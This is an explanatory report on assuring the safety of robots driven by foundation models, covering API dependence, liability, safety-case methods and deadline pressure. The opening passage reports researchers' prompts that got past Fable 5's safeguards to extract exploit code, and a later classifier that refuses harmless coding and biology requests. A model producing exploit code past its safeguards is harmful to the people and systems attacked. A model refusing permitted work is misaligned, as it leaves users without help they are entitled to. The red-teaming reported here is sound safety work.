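Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, with almost no warning. An unnamed source said that the company had 90 minutes to do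 this, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

The cause was a dispute about hacking. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different account, saying that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the chief executive had refused.

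Whoever was right, a company using the model for robots had no part in the dispute and couldn't have prevented the outcome. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own platforms the next day. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the suspension at 19 days, or 456 hours. A service with 99.9% availability would take 52 years to accumulate that much downtime. A safe stop would have prevented injuries, but the customer would have had no robots for those 19 days, losing about 26,000 working hours across the warehouse fleet.

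Actual losses were probably smaller, because customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But moving a robot to another model requires new safety evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends checking validation procedures and sector rules before switching. The firm also advises companies to look for automatic rerouting, since some systems adopt the newest model or a substitute without anyone deciding to.

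Fable 5 behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic sends whatever it blocks to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Some users reported worse performance and refusals of basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. An order to carry a box to packing station 3 is unlikely to trigger such a filter, but requests from a laboratory robot that handles bacterial cultures might. The robot would need to recognise a refusal or an answer from a different model and respond safely.

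The same article describes another way to lose a supplier. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its AI without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products.

### What can an integrator find out?

To argue that a remote model is safe enough, the integrator needs to know what data it was trained on, when anything about it changes, and what has gone wrong for other customers. With an API, the integrator has mostly its own observations to go on. It should record every image, reply, delay and version name, because this may be the only usable record after an accident. It can also read the model card and the provider's test results, but it can't count the kneeling workers in the training images or inspect the servers.

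Incident reports depend largely on the provider's goodwill. Anthropic says it doesn't normally share as much technical detail as it did in the postmortem, so an integrator can't assume it will get a similar account of the next fault.

Keeping more evidence can reduce privacy. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A similar rule would leave a month of pictures of a warehouse's workers on another company's computers. Those pictures might help investigate an accident, but the integrator could keep its own copy on site for that.

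A contract can add some of what is missing, such as a fixed version, notice of changes and prompt reports of faults. Promises about uptime are less useful for safety, because the usual remedy for an outage is a credit against the bill. The provider may also rule out safety-critical use, as Google does in its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2. An integrator that put that model in charge of the stopping function would first have to explain why it had disregarded this restriction.

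### What nine government agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint guidance published on 3 December 2025 by nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC. The guidance uses "safety" in the sense of IEC 61508, so its advice concerns physical harm as well as hacking.

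The agencies' main conclusion is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, which would give operators false information. The agencies don't calculate a failure rate, but the warehouse figures lead to the same conclusion.

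The advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC allows some AI near machinery. They describe small, pre-trained predictive models that run on local controllers, where they detect anomalies or even help maintain a known safe state. They place language models mainly on the business network, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. A model that tells robots where to drive is much closer to the machinery than those language models are.

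CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on the premises, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They warn that cloud connections can add delay and give attackers new routes into the system. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and nobody outside has standing access to the plant. An API-based planner fits this design only partly. The robot starts each exchange, so the provider doesn't need standing access, but every reply carries an instruction that moves the robot.

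The agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for when to use it. Staff have to remain able to do the work themselves, since people who rely on AI get out of practice. For the warehouse, that might mean running a practice shift with forklifts and paper lists.

They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before an operator notices. Nobody can approve 100 robot decisions a second, so the integrator could reserve human approval for rarer steps, such as reopening a closed aisle.

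Disclosure is probably the most useful item for an integrator. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, vendors should tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors already report security holes, but they would also have to report, for example, that the model mistakes kneeling people for sacks. Buyers should also ask for a list of the product's software components, the locations where its models run, and a way to switch off the AI features.

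The guidance is voluntary and intended for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. A national grid operator may be able to negotiate these terms, but a company with 100 warehouse robots probably can't get a large AI provider to rewrite its contract.

### Who pays when a remote model injures someone

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or reached through the cloud, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer.

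Suppose a robot hits the kneeling man because the remote model's output made it continue. He can claim against the integrator, which made the robot. He may also be able to claim against the model's provider. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled its integration. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions can count as a component. A contract can divide the cost between the two companies, but the injured man is not a party to it.

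A manufacturer is responsible for a service under its control, meaning one that it builds in or agrees to let someone else connect. Providing a socket or an open interface doesn't alone count as agreement. A customer that connects a model to the robots on its own, and so changes them substantially, may legally become a manufacturer.

The timer also matters legally. An internet provider isn't liable as a component maker when its connection fails, but a product can be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its connection, as a robot would if it kept moving during an outage.

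Courts will find it harder to decide whether the model itself is defective. The provider might argue that a general-purpose model will sometimes mislabel a picture and that the provider's terms excluded safety-critical use. Under the directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a court considers the product's intended purpose and how its maker presented it when deciding how much safety people may expect, so the exclusion could still help the provider. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

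Under the rules, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. If one of the 100 robots injures someone because of an error in weights they all share, a court may find the other 99 defective too.

Running an open model on the robot can leave the integrator with more of the liability. If a manufacturer uses free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity in a product, only the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software. Many open models come from companies, so the developer won't always be exempt.

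Liability gives both companies a reason to be careful and compensates people after an injury, but it does not produce the SIL 2 evidence that the integrator lacks.

### The case for using an API

Defenders of remote models can point out that a large provider has far more engineers than an integrator and that its models get far more use. An integrator that runs its own server has to find compiler bugs itself, and a fault that affects one customer in 10,000 would probably never show up in a single warehouse. A provider with millions of users may hear of such a fault within days and correct it for everyone. In the 2025 case, reports from users helped Anthropic isolate the faults, and it now plans to test its live systems continuously.

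Remote models can also make better decisions than models small enough to run on the robot. An integrator that replaces the API with an onboard model could remove the network risk, but the robot might then, for example, obey harmful orders that the best models in Cui and colleagues' tests almost always refused.

This is a strong argument for using large models somewhere in the system, but a weaker one for trusting them with safety, because providers test mainly for the risks that worry most of their users and the public. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Those tests provide no evidence about how the model would handle a person kneeling in a warehouse aisle.

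The choice of host can make a large difference. During the 2025 routing fault, misrouted requests peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's cloud, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults didn't affect those clouds. A provider could also run a dedicated copy of the model for one customer, with a fixed version and no other customers' requests in the batch. This should make delays and outputs more predictable, but it would not have prevented the Fable 5 suspension, which affected customers on every cloud.

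Private hosting removes more of the dependence because the model runs on a server that the integrator or its customer controls, perhaps in the warehouse's equipment room. The table compares private hosting with an ordinary API and with a model on the robot.

| | API | Privately hosted | On board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Provider | Integrator or customer | Integrator or customer |
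| Source of delay | Internet, provider's queue and computing time | Site network, own queue and computing time | Computing time |
| Effect of a network failure | Robot must stop or use its fallback | The same, if the site network fails | Model keeps running |
| Who controls changes | Provider | Integrator or customer | Integrator or customer |
| Same output for the same input | Not assured | Possible with suitable software, at some cost in speed | Possible with suitable software |
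| Sudden withdrawal | Possible, as with Fable 5 | Harder once the weights are on site, though a licence can end | The same as private hosting |
| Evidence on training data | What the provider releases | Usually no more | Usually no more |
| Choice of models | Includes the largest | Limited to available weights and the site's server | Limited to available weights and the robot's computer |

From left to right, the integrator gains control over versions and timing but seldom learns more about the training data. A model on the robot can respond promptly with a wrong answer just as easily as a remote one can.

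### Which roles suit an API?

An API is suitable when the model is used as an engineering tool, because an outage only delays the engineers, and they review the model's work before it reaches a machine. The integrator should record which model version produced each piece of code.

A model reached through an API is acceptable as an adviser to an operator if the operator can check its advice by other means and can do the job without it. The shift supervisor should still be able to diagnose a failing scanner during a 19-day suspension of access. A chemical plant shouldn't rely on a remote model alone to sort its alarms, because the model may leave out an important one.

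A remote model can handle perception tasks such as reading labels and finding boxes. It can also look for dangers that the scanner can't detect, such as a spill, provided that its replies can only make the robot more cautious. A false report then costs the robot time, and a missed spill leaves it no worse off than without the model, as long as the integrator hasn't relaxed another protection because they expect the model to see spills. A model reached through an API is unsuitable for detecting people when their safety depends on the answer.

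The warehouse robot's planner can run through an API if a local timer and guard can stop the robot whatever the planner outputs, and local software enforces speed limits and closed aisles. The integrator must also repeat its count of how often the robots meet people whenever the planner's version changes. For a machine with no safe state, the on-board controller must also be able to finish the task or end it safely without the planner.

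An API is a poor choice for a vision-language-action (VLA) model that directly controls a robot near people. A controller that updates joint positions 200 times a second runs 80 cycles while it waits 400 milliseconds for a reply. A remote VLA could send short batches of movements to an arm that works in a fenced cell and stops when someone opens the gate, since a wrong movement there would mostly damage goods.

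An API-based model is not fit to be part of a safety function such as the robot's stopping function. A timer can deal with late and missing replies, but nobody can currently show that wrong replies would endanger a worker less than once in a million hours of operation. To change this, a provider would have to freeze the model and its serving software for years, open both to independent assessors, and report every relevant fault. The integrator would still need evidence that the model recognises people.

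## How is the safety case for such a system argued?

An integrator that keeps a foundation model away from the brakes still has to convince an assessor that the whole robot is safe. The evidence may include brake measurements, scanner failure data, code reviews and staged tests. The safety case has to explain why this evidence, taken together, shows that the robot is safe. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. They stress that engineers should start the case when development begins and keep revising it until the robot goes out of service.

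### How engineers draw the argument

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The diagram starts at the top with a goal, which is a claim such as "the robot stops before it touches a person". A strategy below it describes how smaller claims establish the larger one, for instance by covering the scanner and the brakes separately. Context boxes give the conditions in which the claim holds, such as this warehouse and a top speed of 1.5 m/s. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof, such as that nobody runs in the aisles. The diagram ends at the bottom with evidence, which GSN calls a "solution", such as a report of measured stops. A small diamond marks any claim that nobody has supported yet.

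Safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case template for AI that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. An integrator would make the same mistake by writing "the model detects kneeling workers" and attaching a report of 100 successful trials with a dummy in one aisle. The integrator would also need to explain why those trials represent every kneeling worker in the building and why 100 is enough. A diagram makes such a gap easier to see, but a weak argument can still produce a tidy diagram.

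### AMLAS and the missing training data

York researchers published a process called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) in 2021. Each of its six stages produces a piece of GSN argument about a learned component. The table applies each stage to a hypothetical case in which the integrator wants the robot's model to recognise people the scanner misses.

| Stage | Work for a model that recognises people | Can the user of a pre-trained model do it? |
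|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Trace the collision hazard to the model and decide how much of the risk reduction it must provide | Yes |
| Requirements | Set measurable targets, such as missing no more than one kneeling worker in 2,000, including in dim light | Yes |
| Data | Specify, collect and check the images, with separate sets for training and verification | Only for fine-tuning data |
| Training | Choose the type of model and training method, train it, and record the reasons for each choice | Only for fine-tuning |
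| Verification | Test the model on images its developers have not used | Mostly |
| Deployment | Build the model into the robot, check that the robot tolerates its errors, and monitor it | Yes, if the version stays fixed |

The data and training stages assume that whoever writes the safety case controls how the model learns, so a company that starts from a pre-trained model can apply them only to its own fine-tuning. The data rules in ISO/PAS 8800 have the same limit.

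Verification is also hard because the provider may have trained the model on the same public images that the integrator uses to test it. The integrator can avoid this by photographing its own warehouse after the model's release. But if it sends those photographs to the provider through an API and the provider trains on them, they are no longer a fair test of the next version.

If a pre-trained model passes enough tests in situations the integrator can stage, such as 6,000 encounters with a kneeling dummy, it is reasonable to argue that its training data doesn't matter for those situations. Records of the data matter more for situations nobody thought to stage, because they can indicate whether the model has learned from anything similar.

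Feakins and colleagues would probably reject a safety case based on tests alone. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that bird-strike tests are only one step in showing that the engines are safe. They direct this criticism at AI developers, who can still change how they train their models, whereas an integrator can only ask the provider for its development records.

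*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deployment stage also needs a fixed version, which the system's owner might not control.

### What the BIG argument adds

AMLAS covers one learned component and starts from the hazards of the wider system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system, whether its AI does one narrow job or is a general-purpose model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical matters, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects these matters to the technical claims, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including traceability, attention to context, and effort in proportion to risk.

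For the warehouse robot, this means identifying who benefits and who bears the risk before assessing how well the model detects people. The customer gets faster deliveries, while its workers share the aisles with the robots and appear in the robots' camera images. A safety case that covered only the person detector would omit this uneven split of benefit and risk.

The wider scope also helps integrators address abilities they didn't ask for. An integrator might buy a general-purpose model to plan routes, but the model can also interpret instructions such as "park in front of the fire door". AMLAS starts from the component's assigned task, so an integrator using it could easily miss this hazard. The BIG argument gives the integrator a reason to look for the hazard and a place to record it, but no new way to obtain the provider's training records.

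### RAISE and cars that take instructions

Cars have the same problem with open-ended instructions. A passenger might tell a car to reverse when someone is behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods do not deal with this kind of hazard. They propose a method called RAISE and apply it to SimLingo, a VLA with about a billion weights. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SimLingo*) built the model at the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. It drives a car in CARLA, a widely used simulator, using front-camera images and instructions in ordinary language.

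RAISE starts with the car industry's usual hazard analysis and risk assessment. Yu and colleagues list five functions SimLingo should perform, including reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They work out what happens in each situation if a function fails, then rate how severe and likely the result is and how well someone could control it. They set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards. They also extend the analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction in the same situations.

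They then provide two argument templates with blanks for the details of a particular car. The Reject Instruction pattern divides the claim "the car rejects dangerous instructions" into claims about particular situations, such as "the car refuses to turn at an intersection when turning would cause a crash." The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern does the same for the claim that the car accepts harmless instructions. Engineers follow an algorithm to fill in the templates, keep dividing the claims, and search the system's documents for evidence supporting each of the smallest claims.

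Using both patterns matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the claim about rejecting dangerous ones. The safe events have no risk ratings, on the grounds that they involve no hazard, but rejecting a harmless instruction can be dangerous. If a passenger says "stop" because she has seen a child the camera missed, a refusal could kill the child. Yu and colleagues justify the claim about accepting safe instructions partly by the penalty points a car would collect in the simulator for rejecting them, which is a poor reason to call it a safety claim.

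### Does the simulator evidence support the claim?

The top claim in the RAISE case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The obvious place to look for evidence is Renz and colleagues' published results. The percentages below come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes.

| What the safety case needs to show | What Renz and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| The car drives safely in general | It finished 67% of routes without an infraction |
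| It brakes in an emergency | 88% success |
| It overtakes safely | 57% success |
| It gives way | 53% success |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | The researchers trained it to do so but give no rejection rate |
| It accepts a safe instruction to make a U-turn | It failed to follow "Do a U-Turn" in the example they show |
| It rejects a dangerous instruction to reverse | It has no rear camera, so it can't see who is behind it |

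The first figure means that the car failed on about 72 of the 220 routes. The routes are about 150 m long, so it failed roughly once every 460 m. Each route presents the car with a difficult situation, so ordinary driving should go better, but a failure rate of one in three is far from "sufficiently safe", even in a simulator.

One of SimLingo's better results shows that the model connects words to movements, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. A setting called the "dreamer flag" requires the model to predict the movements for any instruction, even "crash into the traffic cone", though the simulator never carries them out. The model succeeded in about 73% of these tests. They don't show that it would reject the same instruction with the flag off, when it is supposed to reject anything unsafe.

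To train refusals, the researchers labelled instructions as safe or unsafe by computing where the car would go and checking whether it would hit anything in the recorded traffic. The other road users in a recording can't react to the car, so a label may be wrong wherever a real driver would brake or swerve.

Yu and colleagues state, as context for their top claim, that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator. Read strictly, the claim covers only a simulated car, which can't injure anyone. To extend it to real roads, an engineer would need to claim that behaviour in CARLA predicts behaviour on the road, and support this with matched real and simulated drives. Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo only in simulation, so no such evidence exists.

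The published results therefore don't support the top claim on real roads, and support it only weakly in the simulator. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system and that real-world driving remains to be explored. They also say that the smaller claims can reveal what evidence is missing, which is probably the best use of RAISE for now. For example, completing the table above would require measuring how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction.

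### A safety case for the warehouse robot

The warehouse integrator can make a more modest argument, in which no claim about collisions depends on the model's output. Suppose each robot carries its boxes in a deep tray, and mesh on the racks stops workers leaning out above the scanner's beam. A short version of the safety case might then look like this.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| G1. The robots do not injure workers in this warehouse more often than the agreed limit | G2 and G3, on the strategy of treating each hazard separately |
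| G2. A robot stops before it hits a worker, whatever the model outputs | G2.1 to G2.4 |
| G2.1. The scanner detects standing, walking and kneeling people at 3.45 m | Staged tests, and inspections of the mesh |
| G2.2. The robot stops within 1.2 m from full speed | Measured stops with a full load on the slipperiest floor |
| G2.3. The stopping function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | Failure data for the scanner, controller and brakes, and code reviews |
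| G2.4. The model cannot block or delay a stop | Wiring diagrams, and tests with the model's computer overloaded |
| G3. Nothing falls from a robot onto a worker | Assumption A1: every load sits low in the tray |
| P1. The robots deliver 99.99% of boxes to the right station | Delivery records |

A complete case would also cover other hazards, such as battery fires and a worker trapped against a rack. It would include a counter on each robot to check that the robot still meets people about twice an hour.

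P1 is the only claim that depends on the model making good decisions, and no safety claim depends on P1. If the model starts sending boxes to the wrong station, the customer loses money but the collision argument is unaffected. If the provider replaces the model, the integrator must check P1 and the counter again, but the evidence for G2.1 to G2.4 remains valid.

Now suppose the customer starts moving cartons that are 2 m tall and 0.3 m deep. They don't fit in the tray, so workers remove it and stand the cartons upright on the robot. A rigid, evenly filled carton that doesn't slide will tip forward if the robot slows by more than

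g × depth / height = 9.81 × 0.3 / 2 ≈ 1.47 m/s²

When a worker steps into the aisle, the robot detects her, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and stops in time, as designed, but the carton falls toward her.

This breaks assumption A1, so G3 loses its only support, and G1 fails too. G2 and the claims below it still hold, because the robot itself doesn't hit anyone. If the integrator had written only a collision claim, its safety case would still look complete.

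The integrator could restore G3 by putting a cage around the load to keep the carton upright, and drawings and braking tests would be enough to show that the cage does this. The integrator could also halve the braking deceleration to 0.75 m/s². But the robot would then need 1.95 m to stop and the scanner would have to detect a walking worker at 5.7 m, so G2.1 and G2.2 would need new evidence.

The cage is the best choice. If the foundation model instead looked at each carton and refused unstable ones, G3 would depend on the model's judgement, and the integrator would need the kind of evidence that it designed the robot not to need.

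### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. RAISE does little to prevent this confirmation bias. Its algorithm includes a step for finding suitable evidence to support each claim, but no step for finding evidence against the claim.

The best-known bad safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who produced it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years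 of flying, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and they call a document that nobody consults after approval "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't explain how to stop a company from producing a bad safety case.

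One remedy is to record counter-arguments. Engineers can write a reason to doubt a claim, called a "defeater", next to the claim and leave it open until someone answers it. For G2.1, a defeater might be "the scanner misses a worker who leans out of a rack". The mesh addresses that defeater but introduces another, "cleaners remove the mesh on Sundays". Yu and colleagues mention research in which language models look for defeaters. A poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so the risk is low as long as nobody concludes that a claim is sound because the model found nothing wrong with it.

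A more radical proposal is to replace the safety case with a "risk case", which sets out what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. An integrator that keeps an honest list of open defeaters gets much of the same benefit.

Independent review is another remedy. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited companies check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence genuine, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that overseers can trace changes. But appointing a reviewer isn't enough. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the company whose job was to give independent advice on the Nimrod's safety case. A reviewer of the warehouse robot should be able to visit the site and run her own tests, since she might then notice the tall cartons that are missing from the documents.

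Lee and colleagues also want developers to update the case continuously with data from operation. For the robot, the integrator could decide in advance which observations require it to re-examine which claims. If a robot stops closer to someone than its braking figures allow, for example, the integrator has to re-examine G2. This works only for things that someone measures. A record of near-collisions would never show that A1 had failed, but a light beam at tray height above the loading bay would detect the first tall carton.

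### What SAFRON is trying to establish

The warehouse argument works because a simple stop can prevent collisions. For a robot that cooks or cares for a patient, the integrator may have to make claims about the model's own behaviour. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked in *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)* how far anyone can assure that robots run by foundation models will behave only "as directed and intended". DARPA considers current methods inadequate for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language in places their designers did not plan for.

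The programme seeks guarantees that state their assumptions clearly. These may be probabilistic, and DARPA particularly wants ones that need little human supervision while the robot works. For example, a researcher might show that a robot enters a forbidden area in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks if its instructions are below a certain length. An engineer could place this result directly under a claim about the model, with the length limit as context.

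DARPA also welcomes negative results, such as a proof that every robot of a certain type has some short instruction that makes it misbehave. Such a proof would be just as useful for a safety case, because engineers would know not to rely on that type of robot to reject dangerous instructions.

Each project lasts up to 12 months, employs the equivalent of one full-time researcher and costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Applications closed in January 2025, and DARPA lists the work as under way but gives no results. It excluded research on human subjects, so the projects won't show how workers behave around such robots. Even a strong guarantee that a robot will obey its supervisor would cover only part of safety, since a robot that carries solvent past a welder may be doing exactly what its supervisor directed and intended.

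## Does pressure to ship quickly weaken assurance?

The people who write a safety case usually also have a delivery date to meet. Showing that this pressure led to an accident requires evidence that the company had a deadline or commercial target, that it cut or overruled a safety measure because of that target, and that the cut made harm more likely. The link between the target and the cut is usually the hardest part to show, because companies rarely write down that they dropped a test to save time, and a technical reason could often explain the same decision.

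### How a deadline gets into the evidence

Suppose the warehouse integrator has promised to deliver its 100 robots on 1 December. It planned to run 6,000 trials with a kneeling dummy, at 200 a day, but has only ten working days left when they start. It stops after 2,000 trials, all of which the robot has passed.

Stopping the trials early means the integrator knows less about the robot, though it doesn't make the robot more dangerous. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 clean trials show only that the robot fails in at most one in 667 encounters with kneeling workers. At 0.002 such encounters an hour, that allows up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, three times the SIL 2 limit. The extra risk comes from faults that the missing trials would have caught. If the robot fails once in 1,000 encounters, 6,000 trials would miss the fault about 0.25% of the time, compared with 13.5% for 2,000 trials. A fleet with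 that fault would fail to stop for a kneeling worker about once a year.

A deadline can also change how managers read warnings. Suppose a robot sometimes fails to brake, and workers jump aside in time in nine out of ten failures. There is a 59% chance that the first five failures hurt nobody, and a manager in a hurry may take them as proof that the problem is minor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster.

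The safety engineer might object, but she can't do much if she reports to a sales director whose bonus depends on shipping by 1 December. The company may also choose what to disclose. Suppose it ran all 6,000 trials, split evenly between four aisles, and the robot failed three times, always in the dimmest aisle. If the company reports only the 4,500 trials from the other three aisles, the assessor calculates a failure rate of at most one in 1,500 and never learns that the rate in the dimmest aisle was about one in 500.

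### Uber's single operator

The crash of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 is the best-documented case involving a self-driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's self-driving division originally put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking.

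The NTSB concluded that the change put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection. About five months after the change, the lone operator was streaming a television show on her phone when the car approached Herzberg. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

Uber itself said it wanted more test cars, and the investigators found that removing the second employee from the cars increased the risk. Uber disputed that it had cut a safety measure. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the second employee was there to collect feedback. Even if that was the assigned job, a second person in the front seat can also see a pedestrian or notice that the driver is watching television.

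The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all of these failings to an inadequate safety culture and did not name a deadline as a cause.

The evidence that Uber was in a hurry comes from the press. Matousek, citing the New York Times, reports that in about October 2017 Uber took steps to launch a ride service "as quickly as possible". Its test cars had driven one million miles in total by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert. The cars struggled to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo was reporting more than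 5,500 miles in California.

### Did Uber weaken the brakes to please its chief executive?

The car's braking is a more doubtful example. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's own software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency. If a crash was unavoidable by then, it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Volvo's simulations suggest that the built-in system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

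In 2018 Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal documents. Some alleged that managers wanted to impress the company's new chief executive with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 the product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres.

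The timing is suspicious, but the engineers gave a different reason in their email, which was that sudden braking or swerving could cause a crash if other drivers weren't paying attention. This is plausible, since immature software raises many false alarms and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. The available documents support the engineers' explanation at least as well as the employees'.

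After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo system could stay on, and it was testing again within nine months. The interference could therefore be fixed fairly quickly. Uber may have failed to fix it earlier because it was rushing, or because nobody thought it was important.

Some of Uber's failings have little to do with pressure to ship quickly. Cameras facing the operators of its test cars helped Uber catch 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. More checks would have taken some staff time but wouldn't have delayed a launch. Uber also had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, made a broader criticism than one of haste when he described an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority",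 as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

*Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email, linked to an employee called Robbie Miller, that warned senior managers about frequent accidents. The email arrived only days before Herzberg's death, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), so managers had little time to act on it. The concerns that staff had already raised about single operators are therefore stronger evidence of an accepted risk.

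Uber also admitted in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reports. If a company judges its cars by how far they drive without human help, operators may hesitate to take over. Former staff also complained of bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had ended them.

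### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful comparison because it used no machine learning. Engineers could read all of its software, and the aircraft went through one of the world's strictest approval systems.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

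Boeing was competing with Airbus and sold the MAX as an update that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Congressional investigators found that Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if pilots needed simulator training. They also found an internal Boeing warning from 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could make certification and training more demanding.

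The investigators also found an ignored warning from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. The safety rules assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

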